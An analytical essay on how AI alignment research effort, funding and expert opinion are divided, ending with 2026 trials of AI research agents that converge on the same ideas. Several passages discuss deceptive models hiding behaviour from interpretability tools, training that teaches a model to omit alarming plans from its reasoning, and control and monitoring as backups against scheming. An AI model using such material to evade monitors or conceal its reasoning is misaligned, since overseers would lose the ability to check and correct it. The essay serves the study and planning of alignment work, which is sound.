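Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety for 2025 describes more than 50 lines of research. Some researchers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Others read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, or trace unwanted behavior to the training examples that caused it. A few work on the mathematics of what it means for any agent to have goals. Researchers also differ in how badly they expect things to go. People who clean up training data mostly plan for the average case, while those who work on control or on debate between models plan for an AI trying to fool them.

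The number of research lines somewhat overstates their variety, because about a dozen are forms of interpretability and share many tools. The count may also miss some early ideas, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, used public information, and says it mostly captured work that people can already write papers about.

Researchers are spread much less evenly across approaches than ideas are. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's outputs before release, as most AI companies do. Another estimate puts the whole field of technical AI safety at about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. The two estimates are consistent only if the second excludes most of the company staff who do iterative alignment. Whether those staff count as alignment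 researchers depends partly on the definition, since the same training makes a chatbot both better behaved and easier to sell.

According to Arb Research, iterative alignment assumes, among many other things, that language models might grow into AGI without seeming very dangerous, that progress will be smooth, that a model will find it hard to deceive people the first time it tries, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. If an approach needed ten independent assumptions and each was 90 per cent likely, the chance of all ten holding would be only 35 per cent. The real assumptions overlap, and the approach might survive the failure of some, so the true figure could be much higher. But hundreds of people share these assumptions, so if one is wrong, they would all be making the same mistake.

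Outsiders cannot easily see how the companies divide their effort. OpenAI has many safety teams, but Arb Research found no public alignment agenda for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he "very rarely" gets to decide what anybody works on, because researchers work on what they want to. If so, even a company's priorities depend partly on its employees' interests.

Public funders support a different set of people. The UK AI Security Institute offers grants of up to £1 million through a programme described in *The Alignment Project*. In February 2026 the British government announced that the programme had over £27 million for about 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, with £5.6 million of the total coming from OpenAI (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to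 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed, so about one in 13 succeeded. The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, subjects that few people on a company's training team would have studied in depth.

These grants are small compared with the companies' payrolls. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, £27 million pays for 180 years of one person's work, or a little over four months of work by 500 people. Philanthropists have not made up the difference. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area and Transformer's own main funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the British programme began. ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, had meanwhile announced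 £59 million for a single programme called Safeguarded AI, more than twice the total for the 60 projects. The programme is an unusual bet on finding ways to guarantee that an AI system's outputs meet a formal safety specification.

The grants may also be too short-lived to keep an approach going. Griffin wrote in March 2026 that a second round would open that summer, but AISI says on its page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. It does expect to offer other academic grants. A team that needs six or seven years cannot rely on a programme that may not run again.

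### What researchers agree on

Polls of the field are small and reach an unrepresentative group of people, but they show how much its members disagree. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked readers of an online forum in July 2026 how far they agreed with a series of statements that a panel of 14 researchers had already answered. The results are in *What is the alignment community thinking*, by CaML, a research group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings and chose the questions partly for that reason. The poll received 1,444 votes on 15 statements, or about 96 each.

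Most of the forum readers (84 per cent) agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was nearly evenly split, averaging 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5. One respondent expected a long contest in which each side keeps adapting to the other. Another thought interpretability would keep working as long as developers did not train a model too hard against the tools. People who expect the tools to fail eventually may still want to work on them, because a tool that catches the first few deceptive models could be very useful.

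The readers agreed even more on one of the aims, with 89 per cent telling CaML that compassion should be among the traits developers promote, though a few warned that the word is vague. They were most divided about whether AI safety researchers neglect the suffering of animals and other non-humans. The panel leaned towards the view that work to prevent extreme suffering now matters more than work to prevent human extinction, while the readers leaned against it. A commenter pointed out that about half of the panel mainly study animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, which few people would say of alignment researchers in general.

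People in more senior positions also disagree. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. They broadly agreed that the field is short of skilled people rather than money, but disagreed about how well alignment is going and whether handing alignment research over to AI is a plan or only a hope. When asked to name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent named technical AI safety research, while more named advocacy and policy.

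Alignment researchers have no consensus about what is true or what to work on. Dozens of approaches each have at least a few people working on them, though some have far more than others. Companies come much closer to a consensus on what to deploy, because most of them adjust their models in broadly the same way before release. They adopted this method because it makes today's models useful, which is only weak evidence that it will work on a system that can tell when people are testing it.

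### The case for using what already works

The best-known argument for concentrating effort comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who asks in *What's the short timeline plan?* what a company should do if it expects to build AGI within two or three years. He assumes that nobody will make a major breakthrough in alignment by then, so the company will have to rely on improved versions of its current tools. He argues that it must make sure the first AI that greatly speeds up research is not secretly working against it. It must also keep its model's weights secure, since other safety work loses most of its value if someone steals them.

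Hobbhahn's main proposals build on the fact that many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. If that reasoning is honest and readable, he thinks the company should rely mainly on closely monitoring what the model thinks and does, with control as a backup. Otherwise, it should rely mainly on control and use monitoring as the backup. To keep the reasoning readable, he would accept up to twice the running costs in ordinary use and up to five times in high-stakes use. He also wants much better tests and a far deeper understanding of why models scheme, and proposes a second layer of less urgent measures.

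The field can still pursue more than one method. Hobbhahn wants people to concentrate on the several methods that are nearly ready. He thinks that monitoring in particular takes few resources and is neglected, and that every large AI company should have a full team building it. Much of the work is unglamorous, such as collecting good examples and setting alarm thresholds.

He calls the post low-effort and says the approach throws everything at the problem with almost no theory behind it. He also points out a contradiction in the plan, since a company that will not accept more than three months' delay may not accept a fivefold increase in costs either. The plan also relies on the first system that can speed up research to make its successors safe.

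The better argument for his position is that new approaches usually start slowly, because somebody has to raise money, hire people and train them before the first result appears. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans built on existing techniques are worth most in the 2027 world. Teaching high-school students about AI safety, or building up a strong safety community in China, takes too long to matter much by 2027 but could matter a lot by 2035.

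In Forethought's analysis, whether someone should work on the short timeline depends on how much they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover there. Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 instead of 2027, largely because a sudden transition is more likely to leave a few people with most of the power. Preventing a takeover would therefore save more in the 2035 case. Before allowing for how likely each date is, a researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should prefer to work on 2027 only if she could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but funders probably do not, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry.

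The estimates behind those percentages are speculative and include a judgement about how much influence authoritarian governments will have in each case. The division of labour is more convincing than the numbers, because an experienced researcher can change what she works on within a week, while a funder may need to support a graduate student for three years before the student can lead a project.

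### The case for covering more assumptions

Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) made the classic argument for spreading the effort. Nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so she wanted different teams to work from different assumptions, in the hope that at least some would be right. The most important assumption was how closely future systems would resemble current ones. Researchers who expected a close resemblance ran experiments on existing systems. Those who did not, such as the theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to work out from first principles what a safe system would need.

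She thought a project was worthwhile if it covered a reasonable assumption that nobody else was covering. The institute's work was controversial, but she thought it quite useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. She also named some neglected areas, such as less popular learning algorithms and AI systems built from many separate parts that could check one another. She suggested that funders hold a lottery among good proposals, an idea that Wu and O'Connor analysed six years later.

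Later events have given her argument some support. Her example of progress was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and her post does not mention language models. But one project on her list used human feedback to teach a system to do a backflip. Researchers later used the same technique to train chatbots, and it became the basis of iterative alignment. In 2017, a funder who cared only about language models would have had little reason to support this work. However, this is one success chosen with hindsight, and most of the other items on her list have had far less influence.

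How much a field gains by splitting its effort between sets of assumptions depends on how quickly extra people stop being useful. Suppose there are two sets and exactly one is right. The field has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding in time if everyone works from the right set, and a 45 per cent chance if only half do. An even split therefore gives 45 per cent whichever set is right. Putting everyone on the likelier set gives 60 per cent multiplied by the chance that this set is right, which is better only if that chance is above 75 per cent. But if half the field is too few people to get much done, and a split gives only a 20 per cent chance, the field should always put everyone on the likelier set.

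Given how alignment researchers are distributed now, the first of these cases looks more realistic when only a few people move. In the model by Nunn and colleagues, progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. If five people moved from an approach with 500 researchers to one with five, the large approach would slow down by about 0.5 per cent and the small one would speed up by about 41 per cent. The move would be worthwhile unless the small approach were almost worthless, at least if the five could learn the new work quickly.

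### When one approach is enough

Some sciences have done well with a single approach. Physicists worked within Newton's mechanics for two centuries, and engineers still use it to send rockets into space. Linguists who reconstruct dead languages nearly all use one method, comparing related words and working backwards through regular changes in sound. They have used it to recover many features of Proto-Indo-European, the unwritten ancestor of most European languages, and later evidence has confirmed some highly specific predictions.

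Early nineteenth-century chemists knew that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water, but they could not see atoms. An oxygen atom would weigh eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if water had one atom of each, or 16 times as much if water had two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom. Both answers fit the measurements, and chemists needed the formula to work out the weights and the weights to work out the formula. Different groups therefore studied atoms through the weights of substances, the volumes of gases, electrical experiments, or the way one element can replace another in a compound. By the 1860s they had combined several of these approaches and agreed on essentially the modern formulas. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argues that an earlier consensus would have hindered this work.

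One approach seems to be enough while it keeps turning up new evidence that could prove it wrong, but several are needed when each reaches only part of the evidence. Alignment looks like the second case, as chemistry was, because a model's behaviour may fit more than one account of its aims, just as the weights of hydrogen and oxygen fitted more than one formula for water. The chemists took about half a century to agree, however, and AI systems may be deployed before alignment researchers do.

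Different approaches to one problem are also easier to justify than a collection of different problems. Researchers who choose their own questions tend to drift towards ones they can answer. If Arb Research is right that most visible work is on problems people can already write papers about, a field with 50 lines of research could still be avoiding the hardest part of its subject. More variety would then help only if somebody chose the new work to address that part.

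### Methods that fail together

The argument for variety is stronger when developers can use several methods at once, and whether those methods' failures are correlated makes a large difference. Hobbhahn says a better version of his plan would pick measures with strong evidence that their failures are uncorrelated, or even that each is strong where another is weak.

If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of each safeguard's misses instead come from one shared weakness, such as reliance on a model's self-reports, each safeguard still misses 10 per cent, but about 5 per cent of dangerous actions get past all three, or 50 times as many.

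| Safeguards in use | Dangerous actions that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Three with independent failures | 0.1% |
| Three with a shared weakness | 5.0% |
| Four with the same shared weakness | 5.0% |
| Two with the shared weakness and an unrelated one that misses 10% | 0.5% |
| Two with the shared weakness and an unrelated one that misses 50% | 2.6% |

A fourth safeguard of the same kind adds almost no protection. Replacing one of the three with an unrelated method that misses half of all dangerous actions nearly halves the danger, even though that method looks far worse when tested alone. Funders who judge each proposal separately on its expected performance would probably reject it.

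Developers rarely know how much their safeguards share weaknesses, because the failures that matter are rare and may not appear until a model is capable enough to cause them. They can at least examine the assumptions each method depends on. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Control can work without that assumption, which is why Hobbhahn uses each as a backup for the other.

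Alignment methods can also undermine each other. If a company trains a model until its written reasoning contains nothing alarming, the model may learn to omit alarming plans instead of abandoning them. It would then look better to the training team but be harder for the monitoring team to check. A company that combines methods therefore needs someone to decide which signals the training team is not allowed to use.

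In 2026, plentiful money is a further reason to argue for variety. When money is plentiful and time is short, wasting some on bad projects may be a smaller danger than turning down a good project because it looks strange or its results are hard to specify beforehand. Some people therefore want funders to make many small, unrelated bets, look at the results after six to 12 months, and expand whatever works. Forethought expects that on a short timeline the AI safety community will be fairly rich, because many members have invested in AI companies, but unable to spend most of the money well before AI research is automated.

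That last point also counts against the proposal. Funding cannot immediately supply more experienced researchers, and each strange new project needs someone to lead it. Bets can also be correlated even when their supporters have very different philosophies, because two such teams may still test their ideas on the same models with the same data. And if every project depends on a company adopting its results, they will all fail together when the company is too rushed to consider them.

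### Researchers who do not stack

Hiring more people may not bring an answer much sooner. Workers "stack" if four times as many of them finish a job in about a quarter of the time. Some alignment researchers think their field's most original thinkers do not stack, because each follows her own intuition in a new direction instead of speeding up somebody else's work. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might double such a thinker's pace but could not increase it tenfold.

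In a toy model, every such thinker has an approach that would succeed after 30 years of study. Because all 30 years are serial time, the field finishes 30 years after the first of them began, whether there are three of them or 300.

The model is deliberately crude, and real approaches would take different lengths of time. If an approach is equally likely to need any time between 10 and 50 years, the average is still 30 years, but a field that tries several can use whichever finishes first.

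| Separate approaches | Average time until the first succeeds | With every approach at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 7 | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| 39 | 11 years | 5.5 years |

Concentrating researchers on existing approaches and spreading them across new ones both have limited benefits. Adding people to an existing approach can at most halve the time it takes, and beyond that point more people don't help. Starting new approaches helps a lot at first and then hardly at all, because however many there are, none will produce an answer in less than ten years at normal speed. A community with seven approaches and plenty of assistants still needs seven and a half years on average, which is too long if the deadline is five years away.

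The table also assumes that every approach eventually works. If only one in ten did, a field with a single approach would have a 10 per cent chance of ever succeeding, and a field with seven would have a 52 per cent chance. So the less researchers trust any one approach, the stronger the case for spreading effort in the toy model, even if spreading does little for speed.

With a constant hazard rate, the chance that a piece of serial work finishes before the deadline falls off steeply with its length.

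| Years of serial work needed | Average wait of 5 years | Average wait of 10 years | Average wait of 34 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 10 | 14% | 37% | 75% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 5% | 41% |

The expert panel whose median date for AGI was 2050 implies the longest wait, and someone who believes it has good reason to begin a ten-year project. For someone who expects the deadline in about five years, that project would have to be roughly five times as valuable as a two-year one to justify choosing it, if both were equally likely to work given enough time.

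The evidence that adding researchers does not proportionally speed up progress comes mostly from people who tried and failed to get several leading theorists to work in one direction. It is weak evidence about work that divides naturally into separate tasks. Ten people can collect examples of bad behaviour for a monitoring system about ten times as fast as one. Hobbhahn would like to see about a hundred times as much work on control as one small organisation has been doing. Some approaches also produce useful tools long before they reach their final goal. For example, an interpretability researcher who hopes to understand a whole model in 20 years may build a lie detector in two.

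If AI systems take over much of the research, they might also shorten the part that has to be done in sequence, by thinking faster than people and working through the night. How far they can do this for alignment depends on whether anyone can check their conclusions. They could continue an approach that people had begun years earlier, but they could probably not make up for a field's failure to work out what question to ask.

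### Whether timelines should affect the choice

Some researchers think this discussion gives timelines too much weight. They argue that, at any given moment, it would take about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best available idea. If transformative AI is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. Decisions about training new people require looking further ahead, but only about five years. On this view, timelines matter for how worried one should be, but hardly at all for what researchers should do now.

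This argument is fairly persuasive for distant dates. A theorist with a good idea would do much the same work in either case. But some ideas only make sense on certain timelines. A project that needs 20 years is reasonable if people have 50 and pointless if they have ten. Timelines also affect what kind of AI researchers should study. If transformative AI comes soon, it will probably resemble today's language models, so the details of those models are worth understanding. If it takes 30 years, it may work on quite different principles, and only the most general findings would carry over.

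The recent forecasts are a bigger problem for the argument that timelines hardly matter, because some of them now fall within the 18 months. By the argument's own reasoning, anyone who accepts even the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range for the automation of white-collar work before 2028 should want a good part of the field to put its best current ideas into practice, while people who expect AGI around 2050 can keep looking for better ones. The argument then supports dividing the work between these two groups.

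### Who has to agree

An AI company does not need researchers' consent to deploy a model, so consensus may be unnecessary if a minority of researchers is right and the company's leaders can recognise this. The leaders can also ignore a method that nearly all researchers recommend.

Hobbhahn wants companies to publish detailed safety plans, with secrets removed, so that academics, governments and the public can find mistakes in them. Outside critics can be useful without agreeing with one another, because any one of them may spot a shared weakness that everyone inside the company no longer notices. But publication helps only if the company has time to respond. With three months left, it could correct a faulty test more easily than a faulty training method.

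Control also means a company needs less agreement. Researchers who disagree about whether a model has the right aims may still agree on how to limit what it can do while they find out. Such limits are close to the safe default that makes slow research worthwhile under a deadline, but only for models they can contain. Once a model is too capable to contain, the disagreement about its aims matters again.

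Regulators are in a harder position because a rule has to apply to several companies with different methods, and a regulator who cannot judge the research herself will look for standards that most experts share. She does not need them to agree on a theory of alignment, because she can require a result without specifying the method. Some companies already publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, which, as Arb Research notes, let people measure how far a model departs from the intended behaviour. A regulator could ask for that measurement however the model was trained.

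Companies may then train their models to pass the required test. If they all train for the same test, the rule will give them the same blind spot and make their errors correlated. Changing the tests often and having several independent groups design them would reduce this problem, but it would also make the standard less predictable, which companies dislike.

A national standard might also fail to cover the leading developer. Arb Research judged in 2025 that Chinese AI companies did not attempt to make their models safe, though it saw a growing number of academic safety researchers in China. This is a sweeping judgement from people who say they are not specialists. Forethought thinks that the leading developer will very likely be American if AI research is automated by 2027, but that China and the United States are about equally likely to lead if it takes until 2045. More countries have to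 accept a standard for it to work if timelines are longer.

If governments merged the most advanced AI development into a single international project, the majority view within that project would become everyone's method. A researcher who lost the argument there could not take her idea to a competitor. Hobbhahn expects something similar, with one or a few projects, almost certainly in the United States and under government protection.

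Whether a single project is more dangerous than several companies depends on how many unsafe systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each developer has a 70 per cent chance of choosing a safe method, independently of the others. If one safe system would be enough to protect the world from the unsafe ones, five developers would have a 99.8 per cent chance of producing it, compared with 70 per cent for a single project. If any unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, all five developers would have to choose well. The chance of that is only 17 per cent, so a single project would be about four times as likely to avoid catastrophe.

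The gap is smaller in practice because companies that hire from the same few universities, read the same papers and train their models in the same way do not choose independently. If they always made the same choice, five companies would be no safer than one project, and they would still be racing one another. A project without competitors could wait longer before deploying anything, which might be its greatest advantage.

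An AI project could also keep rival approaches going on purpose, as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos. He could use measurements to decide when to switch, but the director of an AI project would have to fund the dissenters without knowing whether any measurement will ever show who was right.

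## Trials with AI research agents

AI agents could ease the tradeoff between speed and accuracy by shortening each round of research and making it cheaper to add researchers. In two trials in 2026, small teams of agents beat human researchers within days on automatically scored alignment problems. But agents built on the same model tend to start with the same ideas, so adding more of them does little for accuracy. In another trial, four agents all settled on the same data source before they started sharing work.

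### Two contests with human researchers

An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs an experiment, reads the result and chooses what to try next, with little or no human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine such agents the problem of training a capable model using only a weaker model's answers. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong one would reach 80 per cent with correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent scores 0.75.

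Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each had its own workspace, but they all posted findings on a forum and could download one another's code, so they formed a dense network.

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on one team received a different, loosely worded research direction, while those on the other team chose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The other team soon settled on a few kinds of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. But in early development runs, the agents did much worse when Wen and colleagues gave them a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written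 beforehand. That pool also leaned heavily towards self-training, and many of its ideas sounded sensible but did not work.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that published tests measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 shared a forum and a leaderboard and spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the fault out of a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and an automatic check disqualified it if the model became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

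Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents because the humans could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it was partly luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150.

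Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the scores were similar. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. This seems to conflict with the earlier trial, but the agents in that trial received a loose direction, whereas these had to carry out a specific proposal first. All the agents in the later trial also began with the same survey of the literature, which may have given them enough to choose from.

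The problems may have needed little exploration. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used one family of techniques. The variety of methods was unrelated to the scores. That fits the simulations, in which diversity helps only on hard questions.

### How short a round becomes

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) give a complete record of how four agents spent 104 hours on one project. The agents, which were built on the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and had eight processors each, had to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Their assistant scored 67.3 on a set of six tasks, and the manufacturer's assistant, made from the same raw model, scored 66.5. On a second set that the agents did not know about, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9. Both differences are within the margin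 of error.

The agents spent 3.6 per cent of their time reasoning and 87 per cent waiting for results. A typical agent turn lasted four seconds, but a reinforcement learning run took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation another 26 minutes. A round of this research therefore takes about two hours, and faster reasoning would hardly shorten it.

If each round took two hours, the complete network of 100 in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations would agree in less than two days, and the cycle in about five and a half months. The slow six-person network would be the better choice if the average wait for the deadline were more than about two years and four months. With weekly rounds, that threshold is 195 years. Automation that shortened rounds this much could therefore make slow exploration worthwhile on some fairly short timelines.

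That depends on alignment experiments also taking hours. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. If each round took four days, the average wait for the slow network would again be more than a century. Capabilities research usually gets quicker feedback, so agents may speed it up more than they speed up alignment research.

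Computing costs also limit parallel exploration. The four agents' project cost about $11,800, and only 9 per cent of that was for the agents' own model use, so adding agents costs little compared with running the experiments they need. The score reached about 60 after the first $2,400, and the last six points cost roughly $8,000.

Sharing saved time. One agent found that its model was losing points by repeating itself endlessly and worked out a fix, which all four agents were using within six hours. From hour 21 onwards, every new best model combined the training of several agents. The team could use a score to judge whose work was worth copying, and dense communication does least harm when such a score is available.

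### How agents come to work on the same thing

All four agents chose the same main training dataset, a public collection of worked reasoning, within the first hour. It made up 76 to 87 per cent of the public data in each agent's first mixture. Over the whole project they looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets, and none ran a controlled comparison between the main dataset and another source.

The team's later attempts to diversify its data failed. At hour 36, one agent noted that all the team's models were trained on the same collection, and it trained a new one on other data. The new model stayed near 55 points when the team's best was near 62, and merging the two made the team's model worse at logic, so the agent dropped it. The team tried another alternative for one round of experiments, and it also scored lower. Neither was a fair test of the data, because the leading model had already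 received a day and a half of improvements. The leading model may still have been the right choice, but the team gained only about seven points in its last three days, and Zhou and colleagues think its narrow base of data partly explains this.

The agents probably converged because all four were copies of one model and began with the same opinion about what would work, not because they communicated. They wrote no notes for each other and exchanged no models until hour 15.8, when the person running the trial told them that the result would count for the team. They had read each other's files 37 times by then, however, so they were not fully isolated.

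Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the same tendency on other tasks. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. When a group of agents had to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked first. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its models.

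Duplication wastes effort even when it does no other harm. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), three agents without assigned tasks each wrote the same feature, and none of the versions improved the score. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (Murali, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes four copies of a search agent looking for the number of a NASA research award. All four entered the same query, found the same wrong number and used up their remaining searches without finding the right one.

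Chance can lead copies of the same agent to different kinds of solutions. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran one agent eight times on the same programming problem. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the solutions fell into five groups. But each run tended to stay with the kind of solution it had found early, even with a lot of computing time left.

Single agents also give up on good ideas too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. Agents had explored too little in practice runs, so the organisers forbade them to start writing in the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged they had explored enough.

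The rule did not work. One agent planned to spend up to 42 hours comparing three methods, but it got some positive results from a quick test of the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than it had planned. Both began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped them when the results were poor. Zollman's medical researchers make the same mistake when they abandon a treatment after two trials. A rule about how much evidence an agent needs before it drops an idea might have worked better than a rule about hours.

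A narrowing range of ideas can be hard to notice. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a model proposes a change to a program, runs the program, and keeps the change if the score improves. Over 500 rounds, the wording of the changes stayed just as varied, but the number of different kinds of idea fell by 50 to 70 per cent. By round 300, the improvement in the loops' own scores was 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the improvement on separate tests.

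He and colleagues also tried picking changes at random from a stock the model had written at the start. This raised the loop's own score only about half as much as the ordinary loop did. On the separate tests, however, their figures imply that random picking achieved between 81 and 98 per cent of the ordinary loop's improvement. Most of the extra gain from letting the model choose its changes was therefore specific to the score it was optimising.

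### What a shared opinion does to a large team

In Zollman's simulations, each researcher starts with a random estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better, so somebody nearly always tests it. With six researchers, the chance that all of them start below 0.5 and ignore the new treatment is 1 in 64. If the researchers are copies that share one opinion, the chance is 1 in 2, however many there are. A sparse network doesn't lower this chance, because it protects an option only after somebody has started to test it.

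Copies can also make the same mistakes when they judge evidence. Suppose n agents each estimate how well a method works, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average from this many independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between agents' errors | 4 agents | 9 agents | 100 agents | Limit for any number |
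|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agents are worth two independent ones, and nine are worth nearly as much as a hundred. Using different models can help much more than adding agents. For example, suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between agents built on the same model but only 0.1 between agents built on different models. Two agents from each of two models are then worth 2.4 independent agents, which is more than a hundred agents from either model alone are worth.

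These correlations are invented. The real ones in alignment research are unknown and may differ between parts of the work. For example, four copies may agree on which data to use but make unrelated programming errors.

### What happened when researchers tried to restore variety

Several trials tested different starting points, mostly with good results. Murali and colleagues had a model write 16 first queries at once, picked the four that differed most, and started one search from each. On questions that require several facts, the share that at least one search answered correctly rose by an average of five to seven percentage points, with the same amount of computing. Forcing variety at later steps too added little benefit. This agrees with the record of the Athanor team, whose choice in the first hour shaped everything it built afterwards.

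Raising a language model's temperature setting makes its output more random and so more varied. This helped the search agents somewhat, but less than deliberately varying their queries did. It barely slowed the narrowing of ideas in the loops that He and colleagues studied.

They had more success when they influenced the choice of ideas directly. Their system favours kinds of change that the loop has neglected, rejects ideas too similar to recent ones, and returns to an earlier version when gains stop carrying over to a separate test. With this system, 74 per cent of the measured improvement carried over to tests that no part of the system had used, compared with 41 per cent for an ordinary loop. The loop's own score rose almost as much as it did without the system, and on one of the four tasks the system added about 1.4 per cent to the running time.

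Chen and colleagues tried to make the agents' methods more novel by adding a language model judge that rejected any it rated too familiar. The methods became more original than the human ideas by the judge's measure, and their scores stayed about the same or improved. In open-ended conversations, however, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, while the novel method for sycophancy did worse. Such mixed results are roughly what one would expect from exploration, which succeeds only some of the time.

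None of these trials tested delayed sharing directly. The Athanor agents hardly communicated for their first 15 hours and converged anyway. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from their work on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3 per cent with the forum, which is evidence against isolation. But this was a single run, and the agents never got the forum back, so it is weak evidence about teams that work apart for a while and then compare results.

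Cai and colleagues propose the method that comes closest to such a test. An agent splits into four copies at the start, after a third of its budget, and after two thirds. At the second and third splits, the copies keep all the files but lose the record of the agent's earlier reasoning. They work separately for a while, and the one with the highest score continues alone. Across 13 tasks scored from 0 to 1, this method averaged 0.78. With the same total budget, a single long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54.

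On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.45 |
| Clearing the record of earlier reasoning | 0.55 |
| Splitting into copies | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

Judging by their settings, the method used more than half of its budget on copies it then discarded, yet it still beat the alternatives. Clearing the record helped even without splitting, which suggests that an agent's own past reasoning can hold it back as much as a colleague's opinion can. Human researchers cannot deliberately forget their earlier arguments, but bringing a newcomer into a project may have a similar effect.

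Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team of different models might converge less, but such teams remain largely untested. Different models would probably have different preferences, but they all seem to tend to narrow. All three models in He and colleagues' study narrowed, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) compared agent systems on 40 research tasks and found that they mostly struggled with the same ones. The median correlation between two systems' results was 0.77. Some tasks are hard for every system, so this does not prove that the systems made the same mistakes, but it gives little reason to expect that one model will usually succeed where another fails.

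A varied team also has to pool what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups built on the other models, which failed much as the people in the murder mystery did. The large difference between models suggests that newer ones may overcome this weakness.

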